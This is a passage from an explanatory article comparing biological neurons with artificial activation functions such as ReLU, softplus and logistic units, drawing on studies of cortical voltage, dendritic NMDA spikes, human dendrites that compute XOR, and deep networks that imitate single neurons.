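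The voltage a pattern produces also varies from trial to trial, with a standard deviation of about 3 to 4 mV, so a pattern that leaves the mean voltage just below the threshold will still push the cell over it on some trials. The values in the table come from applying Carandini and Ferster's average gain to a voltage that is normally distributed around its mean with a standard deviation of 4 mV.

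| Mean voltage relative to threshold | Rate without fluctuations | Mean rate with fluctuations |
|---|---|---|
| −8 mV | 0 | 0.2 |
| −4 mV | 0 | 2.4 |
| 0 mV | 0 | 11.5 |
| +4 mV | 28.8 | 31.2 |
| +8 mV | 57.6 | 57.8 |

The fluctuations round off the corner of the ReLU and barely change the rest. The result resembles a softplus unit, a smoothed ReLU that the proofs by Yamins and Nayebi also cover. Over a limited range it also resembles a power law, in which the rate grows as a fixed power of the voltage. If the resting voltage is −63 mV, the average in the cats, the last four rates in the table grow roughly as the 2.5th power of the distance from rest.

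*The Effects of Short-Term Synaptic Depression at Thalamocortical Synapses on Orientation Tuning* uses such a power law to estimate how strongly a cell would fire in response to signals from the thalamus, the relay between the eye and the cortex. The law comes from Finn and colleagues, who related the firing rate of simple cells to their mean voltage and how much it varies across trials. A cell can have a sharp threshold in single trials and still follow a power law on average, because voltage fluctuations smooth out the threshold when trials are averaged.

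They also explain why the firing of cortical cells looks so random. In one of Carandini's cells, the variance of the voltage grew less than fourfold across the range of mean voltages, while the variance of the firing rate grew almost a hundredfold. Near the threshold, a small difference in voltage can decide whether a cell fires many spikes in a trial or none. Carandini points out that the voltage at a given moment does not completely determine the firing rate, which also depends on how the voltage reached that level.

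If we know only the mean voltage of such a neuron, we can predict only the probability that it fires. In the five rows of the table, the voltage is above the threshold 2%, 16%, 50%, 84% and 98% of the time. Plotted against the mean voltage, these percentages form an S-shaped curve very like that of a logistic unit. The same cell can therefore be described by a ReLU, which gives how fast it fires, and by a logistic unit, which gives how likely it is to be active at all.

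### Lynn's argument for the logistic unit

Lynn's study, published in Nature Physics in May 2026, starts from recordings of many neurons at once rather than from voltage or a model of the cell. Each neuron counts as either active (1) or silent (0) in each short window of time. Lynn treats one neuron as the output and some of the others as its inputs. He measures how often the output is active and how often it is active together with each input, but not how it depends on combinations of inputs.

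Many rules would fit these measurements. Lynn picks the one with the highest entropy, a measure of unpredictability. An output that is active with probability p has an entropy of −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p) bits, which is 1 bit when p is one half and zero when the output is certain. The rule with the highest entropy is as random as the measurements allow, so it contains no assumptions beyond them.

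The logistic unit follows from this choice. Let p(x) be the probability that the output is active when the inputs form the pattern x. To maximise the average entropy while keeping the measured averages fixed, the standard method introduces one constant for each measurement: b for the activity of the output, and w₁, w₂ and so on for its joint activity with each input. At the maximum, every pattern must satisfy

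ln(p/(1 − p)) = w·x + b, which gives p = 1/(1 + e^−(w·x + b)).

The quantity p/(1 − p) is the odds that the output is active. Each active input multiplies these odds by a fixed factor, regardless of which other inputs are active. This is what it means for Lynn's model to have no interactions between inputs.

Three logical rules show what such a model can and cannot capture. Suppose two inputs are independent and each is active half the time. The last column gives the probability that the maximum-entropy model assigns after being fitted to the XOR neuron.

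| Inputs | AND | OR | XOR | Model of XOR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 0, 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 1, 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 1, 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |

An AND neuron is active in a quarter of the windows, and both inputs are active whenever it is. Only AND fits those facts, so measurements on single inputs are enough to recover it completely. They are also enough to recover OR, because the output is active whenever either input is, and those windows account for all three quarters in which it is active. An XOR neuron is active half the time whether or not the first input is active, and the same is true for the second. Neither input alone helps predict the output, so the model can do no better than chance.

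### Why a ReLU counts as an interaction

Lynn points out that a ReLU, unlike a logistic unit, assumes interactions between inputs. Both units start by adding their inputs, and the difference comes from the function each applies to the sum.

Suppose a ReLU unit's output is its probability of being active, and it has a weight of 0.3 on each of two inputs and a bias of 0.1. It is active with probability 0.1 when both inputs are silent, 0.4 when one is active, and 0.7 when both are. The first input to become active multiplies the odds by 6, from 1/9 to 2/3, but the second multiplies them by only 3.5. The effect of each input on the odds therefore depends on the other, which is what Lynn means by an interaction. A logistic unit that matched the first two probabilities would multiply the odds by 6 again, giving a probability of 0.8 when both inputs are active.

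The result reverses when the effect of each input is measured on the probability scale. Each input to the ReLU adds 0.3 to the probability, regardless of the other, while the first input to the logistic unit adds 0.3 and the second adds 0.4. Statisticians have long known that whether two causes interact can depend on the scale of measurement. Lynn has a good reason for his scale, since the maximum-entropy argument leads to it when the output is on or off. But the argument does not single out the logistic unit for a firing rate, which can take many values, so his result is not evidence against the ReLU as a description of how fast a neuron fires.

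### Results in mice and worms

Lynn applied the model to recordings from the mouse hippocampus (a region involved in memory and navigation), the mouse visual cortex and the worm *C. elegans*. The table gives the figures from the study's preprint.

| Recording | Neurons recorded | Inputs in the model | Variability explained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mouse hippocampus | 1,485 | 214 | over 90% |
| Mouse visual cortex | 11,445 | 108 | 91% |
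| *C. elegans* | 128 | 5 | 62% |

Variability here means the entropy of the output, and the percentage is the share of that entropy removed by knowing the inputs. This measure is stricter than accuracy. If a neuron is active in 10% of the windows, a model that always predicts silence is right 90% of the time but explains none of the variability. The neuron's entropy is 0.47 bits, and a model that explains 90% of it leaves about 0.05 bits unexplained.

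Scientific Frontline's *Behold the neuron, a complicated cell with a simple mission* (2026), a reprint of Yale's press release, describes how Lynn divided the activity into simple dependence on single inputs, complex dependence on several inputs at once, and noise. He had expected the three shares to be roughly equal. The article's figures, 90% for mice and 60 to 70% for the worm, are similar to the preprint's.

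One strength of Lynn's argument is that it limits how much complex dependence there can be without measuring it directly. Nobody could measure it directly with 214 inputs, because they can form more than 10⁶⁴ patterns of activity and no recording contains more than a tiny fraction of them. But if simple dependence explains over 90%, complex dependence and noise together can explain at most the remaining 10%, whatever form they take. In the worm, the remaining 38% leaves much more room for complexity, but it may also reflect missing neurons, since the recording covers 128 of the worm's 302.

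The fitted models also predicted patterns among several neurons that Lynn had not used in the fitting, and they reproduced some known features of how neurons connect. In the visual cortex, the 108 inputs were fewer than 1% of the other recorded neurons. Lynn concludes that the neural code is highly redundant, with many neurons carrying overlapping information.

### What the recordings can reveal about single neurons

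The press release says that most neurons "operate entirely like tiny on-off switches". Lynn's data cannot establish this, because he reduced the activity to on or off before analyzing it. If a window can hold up to twenty spikes, any count from one to twenty is recorded as 1. The release also describes the simple part as one input yielding one output, but the model of a hippocampal neuron adds up 214 inputs, each contributing separately to the total.

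Lynn's 90% can't be compared with Carandini and Ferster's 52% either. They predicted a changing firing rate from the cell's own voltage, while Lynn predicted whether a cell was active from the activity of other cells. The two figures therefore don't show which description of a neuron is better.

A more serious difficulty is that a neuron can compute something complex and still look simple if the input combinations that would reveal the complexity are rare. The table shows how much of the XOR neuron's variability the logistic unit explains when the neuron's inputs are active less often, calculated from the same maximum-entropy conditions.

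| How often each input is active | Variability explained |
|---|---|
| 50% of windows | 0% |
| 10% of windows | 75% |
| 5% of windows | 88% |

When each input is active in 5% of the windows, both are active together in only 0.25% of them, and XOR and OR give the same output in all the others. Cortical neurons are often quiet, so a neuron that computes XOR could realistically be mistaken for one that computes OR. Lynn accepts that experiments have shown some neurons to be capable of complex computations, but he claims that simple ones explain most of the activity that actually occurs. The example is consistent with his claim, though it would undermine the stronger claim that neurons are incapable of anything else.

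The choice of inputs is a separate problem, because Lynn did not know which recorded neurons had synapses onto the output neuron and selected inputs by how well their activity accounted for the output. Two neurons that respond to the same edge will be active together even if no signal passes between them. If two neighbouring neurons both computed XOR from the same unrecorded cells, either one would predict the other perfectly, and a logistic unit with a single input would explain all of the variability. The analysis would find a very simple dependence even though both neurons were computing XOR, the only function in the AND, OR and XOR table that a logistic unit cannot compute.

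Redundancy makes this more likely. If many neurons carry the same information, many sets of inputs will predict the output about equally well, and most of them will not be the set that drives it. The agreement with known features of connectivity supports Lynn's view, but two populations can share general features of wiring but differ in particular connections. Lynn says each neuron has about 10,000 connections, far more than the 108 or 214 inputs in his models.

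Silencing some of the chosen inputs would be a better test. If the weights describe real influence, the output neuron's activity should change by the amount they predict. In the worm, researchers could also refit the model using only neurons connected in the connectome, and see how much of the 62% remains.

The ideal experiment on a cortical neuron would record all the input to its synapses along with its spikes. Neuroscientists writing on LessWrong in *Model reduction as interpretability* say that measuring this input is not yet feasible. They instead took a detailed simulation of the rat cortex, in which every input is available, and simplified it for one case, an anaesthetised rat whose whisker is touched. Restricting the conditions kept the description accurate and readable but made it less general. Simulations like this can test the logistic unit against a neuron's actual inputs, provided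 the simulated cell is accurate. So simple a description has not always been enough. Other researchers needed an artificial network several layers deep to reproduce the spikes of one simulated cortical neuron.

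## Which parts of a neuron behave like a ReLU

A neuron's inputs arrive on dozens of branches, which do some of the computing. If each branch behaved like a ReLU, the neuron would be a small network of ReLUs. In recordings from rats, thin branches add weak excitatory inputs linearly, as a ReLU would. Stronger inputs produce a larger response than a ReLU would give, up to a ceiling. Some branches in other cells appear to add inputs less than linearly, and some human branches respond less as the input grows. The closest match to a ReLU is the step from voltage to firing rate at the cell body.

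### The neuron as a two-layer network

Poirazi, Brannon and Mel (2003), in *Pyramidal neuron as two-layer neural network*, simulated a pyramidal cell from the hippocampus in detail and activated dozens of synapses across its dendrites. They found that a simple formula predicted the firing rate. Each of the cell's several dozen long, thin end branches adds up its own inputs and passes the total through an S-shaped function g. The cell body adds the results and converts the sum into a firing rate with a second function f:

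rate = f(a₁g(z₁) + a₂g(z₂) + …)

Here z₁ is the weighted sum of the inputs on the first branch, and a₁ is how strongly that branch affects the cell body. An artificial network with one hidden layer has the same formula, with hidden units in place of branches.

A point neuron has no g, so where an input lands doesn't matter. In the two-layer neuron, two inputs on the same branch pass through g together, while inputs on different branches pass through g separately and are then added. An experimenter can therefore distinguish the two models by moving one input to another branch.

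### Two electrodes on one branch or two

Alon Polsky, Bartlett Mel and Jackie Schiller did this experiment in 2004 on large pyramidal cells in slices of rat cortex. They filled each cell with a dye that lights up where calcium enters, to see which synapses were active. Two fine electrodes each activated synapses on a patch of branch 3 to 8 micrometres long, while a third recorded the voltage at the cell body. They stimulated each patch alone, then both together, and compared the joint response with the sum of the separate ones. Each stimulus was usually a pair of pulses 20 ms apart.

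When the patches were on different branches, the response to stimulating them together matched the sum of the separate responses over a wide range and slightly exceeded it for very strong stimuli.

When the patches were 20 to 40 micrometres apart on the same branch, weak inputs still added linearly. Above a threshold that averaged 3.3 mV at the cell body, the joint response was larger than the sum of the separate responses, by a factor of about 2.6 at the threshold. With still stronger stimuli, it fell below the sum. In most of those cases, one patch had already set off a local spike by itself, and the branch could deliver little more current.

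No point neuron can reproduce this, whatever its output function, because it would treat both arrangements alike. The results support the two-layer neuron, but not quite one unit per branch. The large excess appeared only when the patches were less than 40 micrometres apart. Between 45 and 80 micrometres it was modest, and beyond that, or across a branching point, the inputs added almost linearly. Since a branch can be hundreds of micrometres long, it may contain several overlapping units with no fixed borders, whereas every input in an artificial network belongs to a definite unit.

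The experiments also tested only one or two branches at a time, with inputs too weak to make the cell fire. They don't show how the branches combine when many are active and the cell is firing.

### What the NMDA receptor does

Most of the excess comes from the NMDA receptor, a channel found at excitatory synapses. It opens when the neurotransmitter glutamate binds to it, but at rest a magnesium ion blocks it, and the ion leaves only when the local voltage rises. A weak input therefore drives little current through these channels. If a second input nearby raises the voltage enough, some of the channels unblock, and the current they let in raises the voltage further, which unblocks more. This local surge is called an NMDA spike. It levels off as the blocked channels run out and the voltage approaches the level at which current stops flowing in.

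Polsky and colleagues tested this with drugs that block the receptor. In seven of ten neurons, the excess disappeared. Weak inputs still added linearly, and stronger ones added linearly or less than linearly. In the other three neurons, the excess shrank by about 80%, and sodium channels may have produced the remainder.

The timing also fits NMDA receptors, which act over tens of milliseconds. The excess appeared when the second stimulus came within 40 ms of the first, and it weakened most noticeably after 15 to 25 ms. At longer delays the inputs added linearly. A ReLU has no such time window, because its output depends only on its current input.

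### A formula for one branch

Lauditi, Malatesta and colleagues (2025), in *Impact of Dendritic Nonlinearities on the Computational Capabilities of Neurons*, fitted a formula to these data. They scaled the response so that 1 is the branch's ceiling, about 15 mV in the recordings. For a total input x, the branch's output is

- g(x) = max(0, x) for x below 0.33
- g(x) = 1.34/(1 + e^(−15(x − 0.33))) − 0.34 for x of 0.33 or more.

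Below 0.33, or about 5 mV, this function is exactly a ReLU. At 0.33 the slope jumps from 1 to about 5. From there the curve is the upper half of a stretched logistic function, which flattens out at 1.

Two inputs of 0.25 on separate branches each produce 0.25, so the cell body receives 0.50. On the same branch, the inputs add up to 0.50, and the branch outputs 1.34/(1 + e^(−2.55)) − 0.34, or about 0.90. In the units of the recordings, these results are 7.5 mV for separate branches and 13.5 mV for the same branch. ReLU branches would give 0.50 in both cases. The table repeats the calculation for weaker and stronger pairs.

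| Each input | Separate branches | Same branch | ReLU branches, either way |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| 0.15 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.90 | 0.50 |
| 0.40 | 1.31 | 1.00 | 0.80 |
| 0.60 | 1.95 | 1.00 | 1.20 |

The constants are uncertain because they come from one graph of a single branch's responses. The data allow a threshold anywhere from 0.25 to 0.34 and a steepness from 10 to about 124. Across those ranges, two inputs of 0.25 on one branch give an output between 0.78 and 1.00, well above the ReLU's 0.50.

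A more basic objection is that no fixed curve describes a branch. Singh and Zald (2015), in *A simple transfer function for nonlinear dendritic integration*, argue that an S-shaped function is implausible and propose one that depends on where on the branch the inputs arrive. *A multilayer-multiplexer network processing scheme based on the dendritic integration* found that the curve in a simulated hippocampal cell changed with both the size of the input and the number of active synapses. The effect of distance in the rat experiments also suggests that the curve is not fixed. Lauditi's formula is probably best read as describing inputs that arrive close together in space and time.

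### How far the match with a ReLU goes

The lower part of Lauditi's formula is probably the most direct case for treating a small patch of neuron as a ReLU, but it applies only when the cell is not firing and the inputs are excitatory, lie within a few tens of micrometres of each other, and arrive within about 40 ms. Their joint effect at the cell body must also stay below about 5 mV in the fitted branch, or 3.3 mV on average across the 20 cases in which Polsky and colleagues measured the threshold. If one other cell contributes 0.4 to 1 mV, as is typical in the cortex, roughly three to twelve such inputs on the same stretch would exceed that limit.

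*High synaptic threshold for dendritic NMDA spike generation* found that pyramidal cells from the upper layers of the human cortex can produce NMDA spikes, but much less readily than rodent cells. A human branch might therefore keep adding inputs linearly at levels that would trigger a spike in a rat branch.

Even within the range, nobody observed the bend at zero that defines a ReLU. Polsky and colleagues used only excitatory inputs, so they never measured the response to negative input. Lauditi and colleagues set that response to zero for simplicity, as a rough approximation of inhibition that short-circuits a branch instead of lowering its voltage. The measurements below 0.33 fit the straight line y = x just as well as max(0, x).

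The difference matters because a ReLU that never receives a negative total passes its input through unchanged. If every input is excitatory and the branches have no thresholds of their own, a neuron with ReLU branches is equivalent to a point neuron. The flat half of the curve affects the computation only if inhibition can push a branch's total below zero. Researchers could test this by holding an excitatory input fixed while increasing inhibition on the same branch. If the branch behaves like a ReLU, its response should fall linearly to zero and stay there.

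Other papers compare a ReLU to the whole cell. *Drawing Inspiration from Biological Dendrites to Empower Artificial Neural Networks* (2021) likens the positive part of a ReLU to the curve relating a neuron's firing rate to its input current, but it describes the responses of dendritic branches as S-shaped. Even for the whole cell, *Model-brain comparison using inter-animal transforms* (2025) replaced the ReLU with a softplus, because noise rounds off the bend, as it did in the cat recordings.

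A modeller who wants to keep ReLUs can use several for each branch. The combination

ReLU(x) + 3·ReLU(x − 0.33) − 4·ReLU(x − 0.5)

rises with a slope of 1, then 4, and then stays level. It is never more than about 0.11 away from Lauditi's curve, so three ReLUs can do roughly the work of one such branch.

### What the ceiling adds to memory

Lauditi and colleagues also calculated how much the shape of the branch function affects what a neuron can learn. They gave a model neuron random patterns of active and silent inputs, and randomly chose whether the correct answer to each was to fire or stay silent. Storage capacity is the largest number of patterns per synapse that the neuron can classify correctly. The model's synapses are all excitatory, and inhibition is represented by a threshold on each branch and another at the cell body. Without nonlinear branches, the capacity is 1 pattern per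 synapse when half the inputs are active and half the correct answers are "fire".

The capacity depends on the branch threshold, θ_d. The threshold has to cancel the average excitation, so a higher threshold goes with stronger synapses, which make a branch's total vary more from pattern to pattern. When the neuron has learned few patterns, the standard deviation of the total is about 1.4 times θ_d. At a threshold of 0.05, the standard deviation is only 0.07, so most patterns fall on the straight part of the curve and the branches add little to the capacity. At a threshold of 1, many totals exceed the ceiling.

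A branch with a ceiling then acts increasingly like a switch that is either off or fully on. A ReLU never does, because multiplying its input by ten multiplies its output by ten. Lauditi and colleagues found that, for large thresholds θ_d, capacity grows as 0.96 ln θ_d with ReLU branches and as 3.52 θ_d with saturating ReLUs, which stop rising at 1.

| θ_d | Capacity with ReLU branches | Capacity with saturating branches |
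|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.2 | 35 |
| 100 | 4.4 | 352 |

These figures greatly exaggerate what a real neuron would lose by having ReLU branches. The calculation assumes an unlimited number of branches and gives an upper bound. For 30 to 100 branches, Lauditi and colleagues put the limit at 6 to 7 patterns per synapse, though their formula gives 9 to 11 if it uses the natural logarithm. They also estimate that θ_d is between 0.01 and 1 in real neurons, a range in which the formulas for large thresholds do not apply.

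In more realistic simulations, they trained a neuron with 999 synapses on 27 branches, using the branch function fitted to the rat data. At a threshold of 0.78, it learned 2.4 patterns per synapse, more than twice the maximum for a neuron without nonlinear branches. This shows that nonlinear branches are useful at plausible thresholds, but the comparison is with a point neuron, not a neuron with ReLU branches, which also add some capacity.

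### Branches that add less than linearly

A ReLU's curve bends only upwards, so a single ReLU can add excitatory inputs linearly or more than linearly, but never less than linearly. With a threshold of 1, for example, two inputs of 1.5 produce 0.5 each on their own and 2 together. With a threshold of zero, they add exactly linearly.

Some branches of fast-spiking basket cells probably add their inputs less than linearly. These cells inhibit many of their neighbours, and researchers have usually treated them as point neurons. Tzilivaki, Kastellakis and Poirazi (2019), in *Challenging the point neuron dogma*, simulated eight of them in detail, five from the rat hippocampus and three from the mouse prefrontal cortex. They activated between 1 and 20 synapses on one branch at a time. In every cell, some branches added more than linearly, because they produced local sodium spikes, and others added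 less than linearly.

The size of a branch determined how it added its inputs. The same input raises the voltage more and faster in a branch with a small volume than in a larger one. This opens potassium channels, which pull the voltage back down before the branch can spike. When Tzilivaki and colleagues gave all the branches the average length and diameter of one group, the branches added their inputs the way that group did.

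They then tried to predict the simulated cells' firing rates with two artificial networks. The first simply added up the input from all the branches. The second had two kinds of hidden unit, one S-shaped and one sublinear. With 60 active synapses in varying places, the first network explained an average of 50% of the variance across the eight cells, and the second explained 80%. If the second network's hidden units were replaced with ReLUs that had positive weights and no thresholds, it would be equivalent to the first.

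The presence of both kinds of branch in one cell is a prediction. Experiments had found the two kinds in different types of inhibitory neuron, but nobody had reported both in the same dendritic tree. The prediction still held after 20% changes in the strength of the main channels, so it doesn't depend on one finely tuned value.

Two ReLUs can represent a branch that adds its inputs less than linearly if the second is subtracted from the first. For instance, ReLU(x) − 0.5·ReLU(x − 1) has a slope of 1 from x = 0 to x = 1 and a slope of 0.5 after that, so two inputs of 1 together give 1.5 instead of 2.

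### Human branches that respond less to stronger input

*Dendritic action potentials and computation in human layer 2/3 cortical neurons* (Gidon, Zolnik and colleagues, 2020) describes a response even less like a ReLU's. The researchers used slices of cortex that surgeons had removed from patients with epilepsy or tumours, and injected current directly into the dendrites of pyramidal cells. Many of the dendrites produced a previously undescribed kind of calcium spike, which was largest when the current only just reached the threshold and shrank as the current increased.

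In 12 dendrites, the spike shrank roughly exponentially as the current rose above the threshold, with a decay constant of 0.39 times the threshold current. A current 39% above the threshold produces a spike about 37% as large as the largest one, and a current twice the threshold produces one about 8% as large. In one cell, currents of 260 and 275 picoamperes into the dendrite made the cell body fire, while weaker and stronger currents did not.

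A branch like this could compute XOR, whose output is active when exactly one of two inputs is active. One input brings the branch to its peak, and both together take it past the peak. Gidon and colleagues demonstrated this in a simulated neuron with two groups of 25 synapses. Either group alone produced a large spike, and both together produced a much smaller one.

Like a logistic unit, a single ReLU cannot compute XOR, nor can any unit whose output never falls as its total rises. Suppose the unit has weights w₁ and w₂ and a bias b, and counts as active when its total exceeds some level T. To compute XOR, the total must exceed T when either input is on alone, so (w₁ + b) + (w₂ + b) must be more than 2T. The total must be at most T when both inputs are off or both are on, so b + (w₁ + w₂ + b) must be at most 2T. Both sums equal w₁ + w₂ + 2b, so the two conditions cannot both hold.

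Two ReLUs are enough. If x is the number of active inputs, then ReLU(x) − 2·ReLU(x − 1) gives XOR:

| Inputs | x | ReLU(x) | ReLU(x − 1) | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0, 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1, 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1, 1 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 0 |

The combination only roughly reproduces the rise and fall of the human response. It climbs steadily to its peak at x = 1, whereas the dendritic spike is absent below the threshold and largest at the threshold. The combination also falls more slowly than the spike at first, to 61% of its peak at x = 1.39, and becomes negative beyond x = 2. Adding a third term, ReLU(x − 2), keeps it at zero there.

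The alternative is to change the unit's activation function. *Non-linear Neurons with Human-like Apical Dendrite Activations* (Georgescu, Ionescu and colleagues, 2020) introduces the function max(0, x)·e^(1−x), which peaks at x = 1 and then declines. With a weight of 5 on each of two binary inputs and a bias of −4, x is −4 when neither input is on, 1 when one is on and 6 when both are on. The outputs are 0, 1 and 0.04, so a single unit computes XOR.

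It is unclear how often human neurons use such a mechanism. In 20 of the 37 cells that Gidon and colleagues classified, the dendritic spikes did not make the cell body fire. Among 12 cells in which repeated dendritic spikes did make the cell body fire, only 4 fired less as the current into the dendrite rose. In the simulation, adding inhibition to both excitatory groups restored the large spike, so whether the branch computes XOR also depends on the inhibition it receives.

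Poirazi, who worked on the simulation, told Quanta Magazine (*Hidden Computational Power Found in the Arms of Neurons*) that she already knew two dendrites of one neuron could compute XOR together. She wondered why a neuron that could do this would need more complicated parts.

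## How large an artificial network one neuron needs, and whether it uses that capacity

The two-layer formula of Poirazi and colleagues predicted a neuron's firing rate, which averages over many spikes. Predicting each spike to the millisecond is harder, and the first artificial networks to do so for a detailed simulation of a cortical neuron had about 1,000 units. Researchers have since trained simulated neurons to classify images and sounds. But much of this work used random or artificial inputs. When the inputs are closer to those in a living animal, a single weighted sum can account for most of a simulated neuron's response.

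### Imitating a simulated neuron

In *Single Cortical Neurons as Deep Artificial Neural Networks* (2020), Beniaguev, Segev and London started with a detailed simulation of a large pyramidal cell from layer 5, one of the deeper layers of the rat cortex. The simulation includes the cell's full branching shape and 12 kinds of ion channel. They sent random spikes to synapses all over the dendrites and recorded the voltage and spikes at the cell body, then trained artificial networks to predict both from the same input.

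Temporal convolutional networks succeeded where ordinary layered networks failed. Their units take input from the recent past as well as the present and apply the same weights at every moment. The network that Beniaguev and colleagues describe in most detail has seven layers of 128 units, or 896 in total. According to Quanta Magazine's *How Computationally Complex Is a Single Neuron?*, the version of the study published in 2021 reports five to eight layers, with about 1,000 units in most of the networks.

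The 99% accuracy that Quanta Magazine reports corresponds to the AUC (area under the curve), which was 0.9911 for the seven-layer network. The AUC is the probability that the network rates a spike as more likely in a randomly chosen millisecond when the cell fired than in a randomly chosen millisecond when it did not. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect prediction gives 1.

A network that scores 0.99 can still make errors, because silent milliseconds far outnumber spikes. If a cell fires once a second, the network will, on average, rate about 10 of the 999 silent milliseconds above the one with the spike. Some of these may be right next to the spike, in which case the network has only got the timing slightly wrong. The seven-layer network also explained 94.6% of the variance in the voltage at the cell body.

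Beniaguev and colleagues repeated the exercise with simpler cells:

| Simulated cell | Artificial network that reproduced it | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Integrate-and-fire point neuron | 1 hidden unit | 0.9971 |
| Layer 5 cell without NMDA receptors | 1 layer of 128 units | 0.9913 |
| Complete layer 5 cell | 7 layers of 128 units | 0.9911 |

A one-layer network reproduced the cell without NMDA receptors as well as a seven-layer network had reproduced the complete cell, even though the dendrites still had all their other channels and sometimes produced calcium spikes. After the receptors were removed, synapses on the far end of the long upper dendrite had almost no influence on the output. Removing the receptors also shortens the excitatory current, which decays over about 70 ms through NMDA receptors and 3 ms through the AMPA receptors that remain, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the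 effect comes from the NMDA receptors' dependence on voltage and how much from their slowness. A single hidden unit could not reproduce even the reduced cell, so NMDA receptors are not the only reason the cell differs from a point neuron.

A single branch was much easier to imitate, and four hidden units were enough for one whose nine synapses included NMDA receptors. One of the four units responded most when the synapses became active in sequence from the tip of the branch towards the cell body. The network had learned only from random patterns, but its predictions of the peak voltage for different orders of activation correlated at 0.99 with the simulation.

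### What the size of the imitating network measures

A network of 896 units that reproduces a cell proves that 896 units are enough, but there may be a smaller network that also works and that the training never found. Beniaguev and colleagues therefore call their measure an upper bound on the cell's complexity. London told Quanta Magazine that they "tried many, many architectures" and mostly failed. He said that the relationship between the number of layers and complexity is not obvious, and that a single, enormously wide layer might eventually work.

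The size of an artificial network can be a misleading measure of the complexity of the neuron it imitates. Five numbers define the simulated integrate-and-fire neuron: an excitatory strength, an inhibitory strength, a time constant, a threshold and a reset voltage. The artificial unit that imitates it has 8,000 weights, one for each of 100 synapses at each of the preceding 80 milliseconds. It needs so many because it uses separate weights to reproduce a decay that the simulation gets from one time constant. Some of the 896 units in the network that imitates the layer 5 cell may likewise be there because of how the network handles time.

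The size of the network needed also depends on the operations it uses. *Mapping Biological Neuron Dynamics into an Interpretable Two-layer Artificial Neural Network* (2023) fits the voltage of a simulated layer 5 cell with a two-layer model that includes coefficients for pairs of inputs. Such a shallow model can still be large, because the cell's 1,278 synapses can form about 816,000 pairs.

The upper bound applies to the simulated neuron, and a real one may be more complex. Grace Lindsay told Quanta Magazine that the study compares one model with another, since nobody can yet record all of a real neuron's inputs and outputs.

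Imitation also shows only that the network can do what the neuron does, not that the neuron can do what the network could learn to do. The imitating network's first-layer weights correspond to the cell's synapses, which can change as the animal learns. Beniaguev and colleagues note that the later layers correspond to fixed properties of the cell, so their weights cannot change. In an ordinary seven-layer network, training can adjust the weights in every layer.

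This weakens two popular interpretations of the result. St Jules (2021), in *It takes 5 layers and 1000 artificial neurons*, took it to mean that we would otherwise underestimate the computational power of animal brains relative to artificial networks. Timothy Lillicrap suggested to Quanta Magazine that an image classifier with 50 layers might be equivalent to ten real neurons. Both assume that a neuron is as capable as the network that imitates it. Testing this requires giving the neuron a task, letting only its synapses change, and finding the smallest artificial network that performs as well.

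### Training one neuron to do a task

In *Can Single Neurons Solve MNIST?*, Jones and Kording (2020) built an artificial network in the shape of a dendritic tree. Each unit receives two inputs and passes its output towards a single unit that represents the cell body. The branch units are leaky ReLUs, which pass on a small fraction of a negative total instead of setting it to zero. For an image of 1,024 pixels, one tree has 2,047 adjustable weights. They also connected several trees to one cell body and gave each tree the same image, because a real axon often makes more than one synapse on the same neuron.

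The neuron's task was to distinguish two kinds of image. Each of seven collections supplied one pair, the one that a linear classifier, standing in for a point neuron, separated least well. The last column of the table is for an ordinary two-layer network with about as many weights as the 32 trees.

| Task | Linear classifier | One tree | 32 trees | Ordinary network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | 87.5% | 92.2% | 96.4% | 97.0% |
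| Handwritten letters (EMNIST) | 58.2% | 85.2% | 98.5% | 98.5% |
| Handwritten digits (USPS) | 83.6% | 82.2% | 89.8% | 90.7% |
| House numbers (SVHN) | 51.9% | 58.1% | 60.4% | 77.9% |
| Colour photographs (CIFAR-10) | 52.5% | 56.1% | 57.8% | 56.5% |

The tree shape barely lowers accuracy on handwriting, but the 32 trees do much worse than the ordinary network on house numbers. On photographs every model is close to the 50% that guessing would give, so the tree's slight lead means little. The best results also depend on generous assumptions. They assume that an axon makes 32 synapses on a target neuron, when it makes about four. Each tree also has roughly 1,000 thresholding units, while Poirazi's hippocampal cell had several dozen thin end branches.

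As with ReLU branches, the benefit also depends on some totals being negative. Otherwise the whole tree would reduce to a weighted sum.

*What can a neuron compute* (2026), a preprint from June 2026, replaces the idealised tree with a detailed simulation of a rat layer 5 cell. Its method, TwinProp, has three steps:

1. Train a deep artificial network to reproduce the simulated cell to the millisecond. The preprint calls this network a digital twin, although it is fitted to a simulation and not to recordings.
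2. Use backpropagation through the twin to find synaptic strengths, and positions on the dendrites, that reduce the error on a task.
3. Put those synapses into the detailed simulation and test whether it performs the task.

The twin is needed because the detailed simulation is slow and hard to differentiate, so backpropagating through it is impractical. An earlier network of this kind ran about 2,000 times faster than the simulation it imitated, according to *Single Biological Neurons as Temporally Precise Spatio-Temporal Pattern Recognizers* (2023).

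With the synapses chosen this way, the simulated cell classified images and sounds far more accurately than a perceptron or a leaky integrate-and-fire neuron. It also solved XOR problems with many inputs, random logical rules and 10-bit parity, which requires detecting whether an odd number of ten inputs are active. Parity is difficult because changing any one input changes the answer. A unit that weights the ten inputs equally and applies a threshold can classify at most 638 of the 1,024 patterns (62%) correctly.

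The cell used nonlinear mechanisms across more of its dendrites for harder tasks. Performance fell markedly when the researchers removed NMDA receptors or other voltage-dependent channels, or collapsed the branches. These ablations are better evidence of capacity than imitation alone, because they show that the cell's success depends on particular mechanisms.

It doesn't show that the cell is worth 1,000 units, however. Ten ReLUs in one layer can compute 10-bit parity by extending the formula for XOR. If x is the number of active inputs, then

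ReLU(x) − 2·ReLU(x − 1) + 2·ReLU(x − 2) − … − 2·ReLU(x − 9)

is 1 when x is odd and 0 when it is even. On this task, then, the neuron has matched a network of ten hidden units. A computer also chose the strengths and positions of the synapses by working backwards from the errors. A neuron in an animal would have to find a comparable arrangement in some other way, and nothing in the experiment tests whether it could.

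### Human and rat neurons

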